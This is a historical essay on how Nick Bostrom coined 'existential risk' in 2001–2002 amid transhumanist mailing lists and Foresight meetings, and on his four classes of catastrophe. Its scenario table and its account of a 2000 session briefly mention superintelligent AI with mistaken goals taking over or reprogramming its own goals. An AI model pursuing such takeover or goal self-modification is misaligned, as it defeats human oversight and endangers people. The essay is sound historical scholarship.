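# The origin of the term "existential risk" among transhumanists, and its first classification

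## The transhumanist groups in which the term appeared

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks*, a paper that appeared in March 2002. He called a risk existential if its adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted the possible disasters into four classes, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The term has since spread into academic philosophy and policy debates about artificial intelligence. Its first audience was the transhumanists of the 1990s, a group of several thousand people, most of whom knew one another only by email.

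Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human biological limits. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, an email to fellow transhumanists, Bostrom (1998) offered a version for use in conversation: "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". In a thesis at York University in Toronto, Jeffrey (2025) describes a philosophical worldview that became a cultural movement. That description fits the 1990s well, when transhumanism had both a doctrine and a following.

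The final stage of the transhumanist programme is posthumanity, a society of posthumans. A posthuman has "vastly greater capacities than present human beings have", in a phrase of Bostrom's that the political theorists Bell and Taillandier quote in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024). These capacities include intelligence, emotional life and the number of healthy years. A human mind running on a computer could also qualify as posthuman. The older word "transhuman" meant somebody on the way to becoming posthuman. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, published a list of the signs in 1989, including prostheses, plastic surgery and a globetrotting life. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) complained that nobody had explained how a nose job brings anyone closer to posthumanity. The concept of posthumanity is important to the 2002 paper because Bostrom counts a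 permanent failure to reach it as an existential disaster, even if human life goes on.

### Organisations and people

The first of these groups was the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler, an American engineer, founded in 1986 with Christine Peterson, then his wife. Its aim was to prepare the world for molecular nanotechnology (building structures atom by atom) and help introduce it safely. The date comes from Bostrom's history of transhumanism, a movement he had helped to build. His account is useful on who founded what and when, but his judgements on who was right need more care.

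In 1988 two students at the University of Southern California, Max More and Tom W. Bell, started a magazine called *Extropy*. They meant the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More, a British philosopher who had changed his name from Max O'Connor as a constant reminder to keep improving, drew up the principles of "extropianism". They began with "boundless expansion" and ended with "spontaneous order", which was a political commitment. As Bell and Taillandier show, More took it from the free-market tradition of Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand, and many extropians went further than most libertarians do. They wanted private contracts to replace the state altogether and looked to international waters, cyberspace and outer space as places where this might happen.

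The extropians opened an email list in 1991, and More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute the following year. The institute held conferences, and *History of transhumanism*, a post from October 1997, announced that the proceedings of the 1995 meeting were in print. The email list mattered more than the conferences. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the list and its offshoots attracted thousands of subscribers over the decade, most of whom never met another extropian in person.

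The *Extropians* mailing list's archive index for August 2000 has 1,633 messages, with threads on uploading, life extension, molecular computing, cholesterol drugs, American gun law, the safety of tofu and whether to set up an extropian camp at the Burning Man festival. Bostrom says the quality of the movement's email lists varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best exchanges were ahead of anything in printed books or journals. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive that appeared in March 2026 and holds about 256,000 messages from twenty years, makes this easier to check than it was when he wrote.

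*A double feature on the extropians* lists Bostrom, Drexler, Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the movement's prominent members. Hanson was an economist interested in betting markets as a way to pool knowledge. A thread from August 2000 is titled "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs", his slogan for a form of government in which voters choose the goals and markets pick the policies. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, was about twenty when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to create a machine more intelligent than any human. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, put the founding in 2005, but that cannot be right, because Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes donation appeals that the institute published in 2002.

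Bostrom was at the London School of Economics when he and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*, gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". He and Pearce wanted it to welcome transhumanists of any political views and to avoid the cultishness that critics had noticed at some earlier gatherings. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the association's FAQ. Its journal, the *Journal of Transhumanism* (later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*), published Bostrom's paper on existential risks.

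### The technologies they expected

Drexler made the case for molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the first book on the subject. He starts from the fact that coal and diamond are made of the same kind of atom arranged differently, and that diseased and healthy tissue differ in much the same way. A machine small enough to place atoms and molecules one by one, which Drexler called an assembler, could therefore rearrange cheap or harmful matter into something valuable. It could also copy itself. This would make the scheme affordable, since a population that doubles at every step soon reaches a useful size, but it is also the main source of fears about the technology.

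People disagreed about whether such a machine could be built. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, asserted that non-biological assemblers were impossible. Bostrom replied in 2005 that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. He granted, though, that mainstream nanotechnologists distanced themselves from Drexler's claims and that little of the field's funding at the time was for anything like an assembler. So transhumanists who spoke of the dangers of nanotechnology knew they were talking about a hypothetical machine.

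Uploading is the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Bostrom describes three steps. Somebody first scans a brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into automatic microscopes. They then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, they run the resulting structure on a powerful computer. If this works, the mind continues as software, with memory and personality intact, and can live in a robot body or in a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the person on the computer would be the same person whose brain was scanned or only a copy.

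A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every field. The argument that one might arrive suddenly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993 and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, adding that "shortly after, the human era will be ended".

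Vinge called the event the singularity, a word that caused some confusion. In a loose sense it meant any point at which accelerating technology breaks the continuity of history, an idea the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recorded from a conversation with John von Neumann. In the stricter sense it meant Good's explosion, with radical change in a very short time. Some transhumanists thought such an explosion likely, while others thought progress in artificial intelligence would probably never cause a very sudden break.

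The technologies also depended on one another. Tiny robots might do the scanning for an upload, and a superintelligence might work out how to build the robots. Another thread from August 2000 was titled "No nanotech before AI". Anyone who expected one of these inventions therefore had some reason to expect the others at around the same time.

### Dangers in the same machines

The people who promoted these technologies also warned early on about their dangers. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that if self-copying machines the size of bacteria got loose and could feed on organic matter, they might consume the biosphere. Such an accident is usually called "gray goo". A malicious person could also release these replicators on purpose. As a defence, Drexler proposed an "active shield" of nanomachines spread around the globe, which would deal with hostile replicators much as an immune system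 deals with germs.

The weakness is that a destructive replicator seems considerably easier to design than a worldwide defence against one. Bostrom concluded that there would probably be a period when the weapon was possible but the defence was not ready, and that somebody would then have to keep the technology from people who would misuse it.

There were more ordinary precautions against accidents, and the Foresight Institute drew up safety guidelines for developers. Bostrom lists several such measures: engineers could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them from working. Bostrom thought accident a smaller worry than malice, because these rules help people who want to be careful but do not stop someone who wants to cause a disaster.

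Enthusiasts did so much of this work probably because, as Beard and Torres explain, the feared technologies were the same ones that transhumanists needed. A machine that could rebuild a diseased body atom by atom could also take a healthy one apart, and people who had thought hard about the first possibility could hardly miss the second. Most scientists of the time had no reason to think about either.

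Not every extropian was troubled by the prospect of machines replacing humanity. *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait of the group, includes a 1993 exchange in which the writer Mark Dery asked the roboticist Hans Moravec about the social consequences of his machines. Moravec thought them largely irrelevant, because people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". On this view, the replacement is the next step in evolution, and people would see it as a catastrophe only if they cared whether anything humans value survives.

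In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier describes how transhumanist pictures of the posthuman shifted over these years from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. Her *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) separates three ideas of what would bring the posthuman about: free individuals who remake themselves, a market that orders knowledge better than any planner, and a rational calculation that adds up everyone's interests over the long term. The third is the closest to Bostrom's. Her account of the shift is right about emphasis but needs qualifying on chronology, because Drexler was writing about runaway replicators two years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

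Gleiberman is more suspicious, arguing that transhumanists talked about safety to make their movement respectable. She sees this as a kind of inoculation, in which a project's promoters admit its faults in advance to protect it from attack. Bostrom's 1998 announcement gives this some support, since the hope of academic standing appears within a few lines of the promise to raise awareness of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the new technologies. But Drexler's warnings are twelve years older than the association, and the strategy document Gleiberman relies on most, by the transhumanist James Hughes, dates from 2002, when Bostrom's paper was already out. The wish for respectability therefore does not explain where the worry came from, though it may well explain why talk of risk later became so prominent.

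### The quarrel over Bill Joy's article

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and an outsider to these groups, brought the dangers to a large public. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he ran into the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after they had both spoken at a conference. He first gave his argument in a brief talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, and then expanded it for the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. His remedy, relinquishment, was to give up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

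More replied on the Extropy Institute's website on 7 May with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which called Joy's proposal unrealistic and accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on the subject. More's annoyance is understandable, because extropians had been arguing about these machines for a decade when Joy, a famous engineer, presented the problem in a national magazine and wanted to shut the work down. But the charge does little to rebut Joy, who could be ignorant of the literature and still right about the danger.

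The better objections to a ban concern its effects. Nanotechnology, Bostrom pointed out, would not need the rare isotopes or large, detectable plants that nuclear weapons do, so a ban would be very hard to enforce. If only the careful laboratories obeyed it, the others would carry on while nobody worked on the active shield. A ban would also block research that transhumanists expected to cure most diseases and to slow or end ageing, and that they saw as the only route to posthumanity.

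Someone with no wish to become posthuman can accept the objection about enforcement, but the objection about what would be lost by stopping is much weaker for readers who don't share the transhumanist hope. The enforcement objection also applies to a system of permits and safety guidelines, since inspectors who could not find a secret laboratory under a ban could not find one under that system either. Joy could have cited the transhumanists' own description of the vulnerable period, with its cheap weapons and missing defences, as evidence for his case. The two sides largely agreed on the hazard but disagreed about whether anyone could stop and how much would be lost by stopping.

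The transhumanists rejected the ban but disagreed about who should manage the danger. Extropians like More distrusted every government. Bostrom thought the market would supply too little protection because reducing existential risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone, including those who have paid nothing. He wanted states to act together, and he wrote that respect for national sovereignty was no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. Bell and Taillandier see his willingness to call on governments as a clear break with most earlier transhumanists.

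## How the term came into use, 2001 to 2002

Bostrom's arguments about governments and public goods come from a paper he first presented in April 2001, at a weekend meeting in Palo Alto, California. The phrase "existential risk" had appeared on the Extropians list by the end of that month, and a draft of the paper was on the web by mid-May. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the final version in March 2002. Most of the evidence for the term's origin is a handful of emails and web pages from these months.

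### The talk in Palo Alto

The meeting was the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates Gathering, held from 20 to 22 April. In the online programme (Foresight Institute, 2001), Drexler starts both full days with a talk on "The Big Picture" in nanotechnology. Speakers billed as "provocateurs" then address the participants in four parallel tracks, and workgroups of at most ten people discuss the talks.

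Bostrom's name is not in the programme, but in the published paper he thanks the audience "at a SIG meeting" (special interest group). The programme lists three such meetings, two late at night for a group called SingularityWatch and one, an hour on Saturday evening, for Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. If Bostrom spoke in that hour, it would explain how Yudkowsky knew about the paper. But participants may have arranged other sessions on the spot, so the day and the room are uncertain.

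The title of the talk is recorded in *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), a one-line entry on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom later founded. The subtitle was "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". The entry went online more than fourteen years after the event and may contain errors. It places the meeting at Stanford University, but the rooms in the programme (a ballroom foyer, "St. Tropez", "Bacchus") sound like those of a hotel. Still, nobody would have invented that title afterwards, and it names all four classes of disaster, so Bostrom had his classification by April 2001. The title does not include the term "existential risk". The earliest evidence that he was using it is an email from eight days after the gathering ended.

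His audience was used to the subject. The previous year's gathering, in May 2000, had the theme "Confronting Singularity", and the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists a session on "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". Participants were to assume that an AI with human-level intelligence was possible and likely within five to thirty years, and that it could redesign itself and reprogram its own main goals.

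The same people went to Foresight's meetings and wrote to the Extropians list. Grigg (2000) forwarded the announcement of Foresight's May 2000 meeting to the list in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*. Drexler, Minsky and Bill Joy were among the expected guests. Grigg complained that he was too poor and too far away, in Alaska, to go, and asked those who went, "like Eliezer", to report back. Because of this overlap, a phrase from a Foresight session could reach the list within days.

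### Yudkowsky's message of 30 April 2001

At the end of April 2001, members of the list were arguing about whether to hold back artificial intelligence. Eugene Leitl thought that Joy was "right on the money" and that everybody should wait until they were ready. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, replied that he could understand an allergy to planetary risks, adding in brackets "what Nick Bostrom calls 'existential' risks" and asking Bostrom whether "that paper" was out yet.

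Yudkowsky sent this message on 30 April, after the talk and twelve days before Bostrom announced the paper on the list, and he credited Bostrom by name. His message therefore comes before the announcement in the list's archive (number 3518, against number 4206), but these two emails don't support the conclusion that Bostrom took the phrase from the group.

He also treated the word as new to his readers. He began with "planetary risks", which needed no explanation, then introduced Bostrom's substitute for "planetary", putting only the word "existential" in quotation marks. In the rest of the message he used "existential risk" or "existential risks" ten more times without quotation marks. By the end he was using percentages, as in "a 20% existential risk", to argue that slowing down could increase the danger.

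At this point, though, the list had Bostrom's term without his definition. "Planetary risks" is a loose translation that suggests a disaster striking everyone on Earth. Bostrom's definition also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved, which the email doesn't cover.

Yudkowsky's question about the paper shows that he knew it was coming, but it is unclear how he had learned the phrase. He may have heard the talk, or he may have seen a draft, since Bostrom thanks Brian Atkins, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Singularity Institute, for comments.

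In the same email, Yudkowsky linked Leitl to a section on "comparative" analyses in his long text on Friendly AI, his name for an artificial intelligence with reliably benevolent goals. In the surviving version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he begins the section by describing AI as "what Nick Bostrom (2002) calls an existential risk". He then quotes Bostrom's definition and adds that badly programmed superintelligence is fourth in Bostrom's list of eleven bangs. Two pages later, he gives the speed of a computer chip as of March 2001. A reader could infer from that date that the phrase was already in use in March, a month before the talk.

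The section cites a paper from 2002, so somebody edited it later, and its definition matches the published paper word for word. The section may have looked quite different on 30 April. Even if the whole passage dated from March, it would still credit Bostrom. The two texts show that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were reading each other's work. Bostrom's published paper cites version 0.9 of the Friendly AI text, and Yudkowsky cites Bostrom in a later version.

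### Bostrom's announcements

Bostrom announced the paper in two places. One was Foresight's website, where, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he described it as a "beefed-up version" of his presentation at the recent gathering. He wrote that he wanted to get a better view of "what I call 'existential risks'", asked for comments, and wondered whether the text might grow into a white paper for the institute. He added that the paper paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology, which would have particularly interested Foresight's readers.

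That note is undated but was probably written at about the same time as his message to the Extropians list, because both list the same two formats for the paper and contain the same joke about Microsoft. Bostrom, by then at Yale, sent the message to the list on 12 May 2001. He said he now had "a presentable version" of the paper from the Foresight gathering, and he included the full abstract. He added a spoiler warning for anyone planning to attend Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin, where he was going to give the paper again.

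Within a few weeks, Bostrom had presented the paper to one transhumanist audience, sent it to another and arranged to present it to a third. These audiences already accepted that molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence might be possible, so he could go straight to what might go wrong.

### One author's phrase or the group's?

Bostrom appears from these documents to have invented the phrase. He said so on Foresight's site, and in the paper he introduces the category with the words "I shall call these existential risks". In a footnote, he traces the terms for his four classes to T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and to the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman, but he gives no source for "existential risk".

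An author's own word is not enough to show that he coined a phrase, since people forget where they first heard one. A biography on a Future of Humanity Institute website credits a paper Bostrom wrote in 2001 with having "introduced the concept of an existential risk", but the institute was his own, so the same caution applies. Introducing a concept is also a larger claim than naming it, since other people may already have had the concept. Yudkowsky's email is better evidence than Bostrom's word or the biography because it comes from someone else, dates from the month of the talk, and went to a list whose members could have objected if they had been using the phrase for years.

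An older message supports the same conclusion. In August 1998 the list was discussing the doomsday argument, which uses probability to argue that humanity will probably end sooner than most people expect. Somebody had objected that if the argument was right, there was nothing anyone could do. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Doomsday Argument is Overemphasized*, answered that people could still reduce the individual threats, such as "black goo", meteor impacts, high-energy physics experiments, nuclear or germ warfare and environmental collapse. He hoped that risks, and strategies for reducing them, would become much more prominent in transhumanism.

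Several of these dangers also appear in the 2002 paper, and the hope of making transhumanists take them seriously sounds like a plan for that paper. But in 1998 he used only the phrases "empirical threats" and "risks and downsides". This was an obvious place to use a name for the whole group of dangers, so he seems to have been thinking about the subject almost three years before he had the term.

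The phrase could still have been in common use within the group, and the best reason to think so is that much of the group's conversation has been lost. Harvey Newstrom, another subscriber, had told Yudkowsky that the list once admitted only paying members and did not let them copy messages to outsiders. Nobody had archived its early days. In his reply, *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) was appalled and compared the loss to the burning of a great library. What members wrote to each other before 1996 is therefore mostly unavailable, as is what they said at conferences or in private email. The group had spent a decade discussing runaway replicators and hostile machines, and a member might easily have put the words "existential" and "risk" together without anyone noticing.

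The adjective "existential" was already being applied to threats. *Timeline of existential risk*, a wiki page, says that "existential threat" spread between the 1960s and the 1980s, during the Cold War, and took off in the 1990s and early 2000s. It also credits Bostrom with "existential risk". The older phrase often describes a threat to a country. A government that calls a neighbour's missiles an existential threat means that the state might cease to exist. Bostrom applied the same idea of threatened survival to intelligent life from Earth, a small change that somebody else could have made first.

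Searches of indexes to the list have so far found no use of "existential risk" before 30 April 2001. The indexes cover much less than the full text of every message, so there could still be an earlier use. The new searchable archive of the list should make a proper check possible.

If somebody finds an earlier use, its meaning will matter. A subscriber in 1997 might have written "existential risk" about a company's survival, or about the dread that existentialist philosophers discuss. That would be an earlier use of only the words. To anticipate Bostrom's definition, the writer would have to put extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential into one category, which people are much less likely to do in passing.

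People have also since used the term without Bostrom's definition. The wiki page opens with a definition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Under it, a risk is existential if it could kill everyone, or so many people that the survivors could not rebuild society to its present standard of living. A world government that permanently stopped all progress without killing anyone would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one.

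On present evidence, Bostrom probably coined the term, at least on the Extropians list. The only independent witness from the time attributes it to him, and the argument for shared usage shows only that an earlier example is possible.

### From the May draft to the published paper

Bostrom's own copy of the paper is marked "First version: 2001". He kept revising it after the May announcement, and the abstracts in the email and the journal show some of his changes.

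The May abstract begins with accelerating technological progress and goes straight to nanotechnology and machine intelligence. In the published version, these come after a clause on "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust". The May abstract already describes some of the threats as "relatively well known", so nuclear war was not necessarily missing from the draft. But the new order better suits readers who had never heard of assemblers, because they meet a danger that everybody recognised before any that only transhumanists discussed.

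Smaller changes bring the abstract closer to the paper's vocabulary. The phrase "disastrously wrong" in the May version became "terminally wrong" in the March version. "Terminal" is the paper's technical term for harm from which the victims cannot recover.

The most interesting changes are to the definition, which Bostrom worded in four ways in less than a year.

| Text | Loss of life | Loss of potential |
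| --- | --- | --- |
| Note on Foresight's site, 2001 | "humankind could go extinct" | "have its potential permanently destroyed" |
| Abstract of 12 May 2001 | "endanger the survival of intelligent life" | "ruin the potential of human civilization for all time to come" |
| Published abstract, March 2002 | "cause our extinction" | "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life" |
| Definition in the published paper | "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" | "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" |

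All four wordings include both extinction and the loss of potential, so Bostrom did not start with a term that meant only extinction and add the loss of potential later. The wordings differ on whose potential is at stake. The note refers to the potential of humankind, the May abstract to that of human civilisation, and both published wordings to that of intelligent life that originated on Earth.

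This difference mattered to transhumanists. Suppose the machines Hans Moravec expected to leave people behind went on to build a flourishing civilisation of their own. That could count as an existential disaster on the May wording, if it were seen as ruining human civilisation's potential. It need not count on the published definition, because the machines would be intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom gives no reason for the change. The full draft may already have contained the final definition, and the May abstract may have been a looser summary of it.

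"Curtail" is also a weaker verb than "ruin" or "destroy", so it covers futures where some of the potential survives, as long as the loss is drastic and permanent.

Two passages in the published text contain clues to when Bostrom wrote them. He mentions Australian researchers who had "recently" made a lethal mousepox virus by accident, citing a *New Scientist* article of 13 January 2001, so he wrote that passage in 2001 or later. He also recommends spending more of the defence budget on counter-terrorism, monitoring epidemics and stockpiling antidotes. In note 23 he explains that he wrote this before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that American priorities had since moved in the direction he advocated but should move further.

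Note 23 is useful because a reader in March 2002 could easily have mistaken the whole paper for a response to the attacks. The paper discusses terrorists who might release a virus or a swarm of replicators, and it defends pre-emptive strikes on states that refuse to control dangerous technology. But the note covers only the passage on defence spending. The talk in April and the draft in May are better evidence that Bostrom had the paper's subject and classification months before the attacks.

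In the revised paper's acknowledgments, Bostrom thanks thirteen people by name for comments, along with several anonymous referees and the audience in Palo Alto. Some of them, including Hanson and Atkins, came from the circles in which the term first appeared. He also thanks Robert Freitas, who had calculated how fast self-copying machines could consume the biosphere, and Mark Gubrud, who had written on nanotechnology and international security. Bostrom's discussion of nanotechnology relies on work by both men.

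The philosopher John Leslie is also on the list of commenters. Well before the talk, his book *The End of the World* (1996) had surveyed many of the ways humanity might die out. Bostrom calls it excellent in a footnote.

Bostrom thanks six more people for discussions, including the ethicist Peter Singer, the philosopher Keith DeRose and Bill Joy, with whom he disagreed about a ban. These names don't identify the source of the phrase, but they do show that its first readers already included philosophers and at least one prominent critic of the transhumanists.

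Oxford University's online repository gives 1 March 2002 as the publication date of Bostrom's paper and marks it as peer reviewed. It appeared in volume 9 of the journal, nine and a half months after he sent the draft to the list.

### Early readers and the abbreviation "x-risk"

Transhumanists were citing Bostrom's paper before the journal officially published it. In February 2002, a thread on the list was titled "Top 10 ways the world will end". Hal Finney, a contributor, had got as far as ecosystem collapse, biotechnology, epidemics, nanotechnology and "runaway AI" in his ranking, and said he was not sure how to order them. Atkins (2002), in *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*, replied on 25 February, four days before the official publication date, that Bostrom's paper was "currently one of the more definitive works in this area" and sent readers to Bostrom's website.

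Atkins was hardly a neutral judge, since he had commented on the paper and belonged to an institute devoted to the safety of artificial intelligence. The exchange still gives some evidence of how far the term had spread. In the passage that Atkins quotes, Finney, an active member of the list, asks what might have "wiped out" the human race a century from now. This is Bostrom's subject, but ten months after Yudkowsky's email, Finney could still discuss it without the phrase "existential risk". Atkins used the term only as part of the paper's title.

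The short form "x-risk" came later. The earliest dated example found so far is a headline from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, dated 8 September 2007. Bostrom gave the talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit, and he uses the full phrase in the opening of the transcript. The abbreviation appears in the headline without explanation, so the institute's readers had probably seen it before. The "x" more likely comes from "existential" than from the X that marks the category of existential risks on a diagram in Bostrom's 2002 paper, since nothing links that X to the abbreviation.

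## The definition and the four classes

The X marks one of six cells in Bostrom's diagram, which he built from two measures of how bad a risk is. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each individual in the group, and it has two grades. An endurable harm is one that people can recover from or find ways to cope with, while a terminal harm kills them or cripples them irreversibly.

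| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |

The X in Bostrom's diagram marks the risks that are both global and terminal, which he named existential. He left a third dimension, probability, off the diagram. Other things being equal, he considers a risk more serious if it is fairly likely and if human action could greatly raise or lower its probability.

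Bostrom's global endurable cell includes some terrible events, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Humanity could eventually recover from either, though many individuals and persecuted groups could not. The cell also includes moderate global warming, a worldwide recession and a temporary new dark age. Bostrom adds that an endurable risk is not necessarily an acceptable one.

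### Why "terminal" includes more than death

Bostrom counts death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for a person, because each radically reduces the person's potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". He also counts the permanent enslavement of a people as terminal at the local level. By the same standard, a humanity that survives forever in a crippled state belongs in the cell marked X, so his definition covers lost potential as well as extinction.

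Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objected that "terminal" in this sense includes outcomes that people endure. That is a fair point about the word, but Bostrom explains how he is using it. Torres's doubts about the rest of the definition are harder to answer. An anarcho-primitivist might think that humanity would reach its full potential by returning to hunting and gathering, and no fact would settle the argument. "Permanent" is also very strict, since by this definition a civilisation that lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered would not have suffered an existential disaster.

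Torres tests the definition with two imaginary futures. In the first, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* is extinct, but Bostrom's definition correctly excludes this future because intelligent life from Earth is flourishing. A definition that mentioned only human extinction would wrongly include it. In the second, the first uploaded mind belongs to a religious extremist. Its copies become superintelligent, destroy humanity and then settle the cosmos in great prosperity. As with Moravec's machines, this is not an existential disaster under the definition, although Bostrom would certainly want to call it one.

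Torres suggests defining the victims as the present population or any future population "that we care about". This definition gives the right answer in both cases, but people who care about different successors would then disagree about which futures were disasters.

Ageing is also a problem for the diagram. It affects all of humankind and kills everyone who doesn't die of something else first, so it counts as global and terminal by the two measures, even though the species survives. According to Torres, this problem led Bostrom to add a fourth scope, "transgenerational", to a 2008 version of the diagram. Torres objects that the new scope concerns time while the other three concern space, and that one risk can have both kinds of scope. For example, a heritable mutation might affect one person today and thousands of descendants later. The 2002 diagram has no transgenerational row, but its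 definition of "global" already involves time, since it mentions humankind's "successors".

### Risk as people see it at the time

Bostrom dates the first man-made existential risk to the first detonation of an atomic bomb. Some people feared at the time that the explosion would "ignite" the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the detonation as an existential risk because he judges risk by the probability people could reasonably assign to the outcome given what they knew.

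His reason is that people have to decide before they know the answer. Somebody who plays Russian roulette with a gun that turns out to be empty has still taken a risk. In a footnote, he suggests that betting odds could represent the best current estimate of a probability, but adds that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings.

On this reading, almost anything can be an existential risk to some degree. To put nuclear war on his list, Bostrom needs only to show that nobody can be sure the species would survive it. Readers therefore need the estimates of probability, much more than the label, to judge how worried to be.

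Estimates of the risk from nuclear war were once high. Bostrom repeats a second-hand report that President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". He also repeats a second-hand report that the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, was certain that the war would come and that everyone would die in it. Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, except a very rare impact from space.

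People have learned to handle fires, epidemics and accidents partly by living through them. Nobody can learn that way from a disaster that ends the species or permanently cripples it, so Bostrom wants governments to anticipate new threats and bear the costs of prevention early.

### Four classes and two sources for their names

Bostrom defines a bang as a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that drives intelligent life from Earth extinct. In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses its chance of becoming posthuman.

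In a shriek, humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but it is only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but then gradually and irrevocably destroys what people value, or leaves only a minuscule part of what it could have achieved.

Bostrom took the names of all four classes from the title of Earman's book *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks* (1995), but nothing else from the book. Two of the names, "bang" and "whimper", come from Eliot's "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang.

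### The twenty-three entries

Each class has its own list of scenarios, including an entry for anything unforeseen.

| Class and place | Entry | What would happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bang 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Somebody releases self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere, or states armed with them go to war |
| Bang 2 | Nuclear holocaust | An all-out war kills everyone, directly or through its effects on climate and civilisation |
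| Bang 3 | Simulation shutdown | The world is a computer simulation, and it stops |
| Bang 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | A machine with mistaken goals annihilates humankind |
| Bang 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | Somebody makes a lethal virus that spreads long before symptoms appear |
| Bang 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Self-copying machines escape ("gray goo") |
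| Bang 7 | Something unforeseen | A danger that nobody has imagined |
| Bang 8 | Physics disasters | An accelerator experiment destroys the Earth or the surrounding galaxy |
| Bang 9 | Naturally occurring disease | A pandemic spreads through travel, the food trade and crowded cities |
| Bang 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A body probably 3 to 10 km across hits the Earth |
| Bang 11 | Runaway global warming | Warming feeds on itself, as it may have done on Venus |
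| Crunch 1 | Resource depletion or ecological destruction | Survivors of a collapse lack the coal, oil and minerals to rebuild |
| Crunch 2 | Misguided world government or another static social equilibrium | A stable social order stops technological progress |
| Crunch 3 | "Dysgenic" pressures | Selection over many generations favours fertility over intelligence |
| Crunch 4 | Technological arrest | The step to posthumanity proves too difficult |
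| Crunch 5 | Something unforeseen | Some other permanent halt |
| Shriek 1 | Takeover by a transcending upload | One uploaded mind outgrows everyone and imposes its preferences |
| Shriek 2 | Flawed superintelligence | A machine takes over and carries out mistaken goals |
| Shriek 3 | Repressive totalitarian global regime | Intolerant rulers permit only a little of what posthumans could enjoy |
| Shriek 4 | Something unforeseen | Some other narrow future |
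| Whimper 1 | Erosion by evolution | Competition slowly removes what people value |
| Whimper 2 | Killed by an extraterrestrial civilisation | Aliens gradually conquer or destroy a civilisation spread across galaxies |
| Whimper 3 | Something unforeseen | Some other slow loss |

Bostrom ranks the bangs by how likely he thinks each is to cause extinction, but says he means the ranking "more to provide a basis for further discussion than to make any firm assertions". He later says that all four lists are ordered roughly by probability.

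The order of the crunches is poor evidence of how likely Bostrom thought each one was. He lists "dysgenic" pressures, an entry that later critics attacked, in third place, but writes that human genetic evolution seems much too slow to have any significant effect before other developments make the question irrelevant. He lists technological arrest below it, though he doesn't dismiss that risk in the same way.

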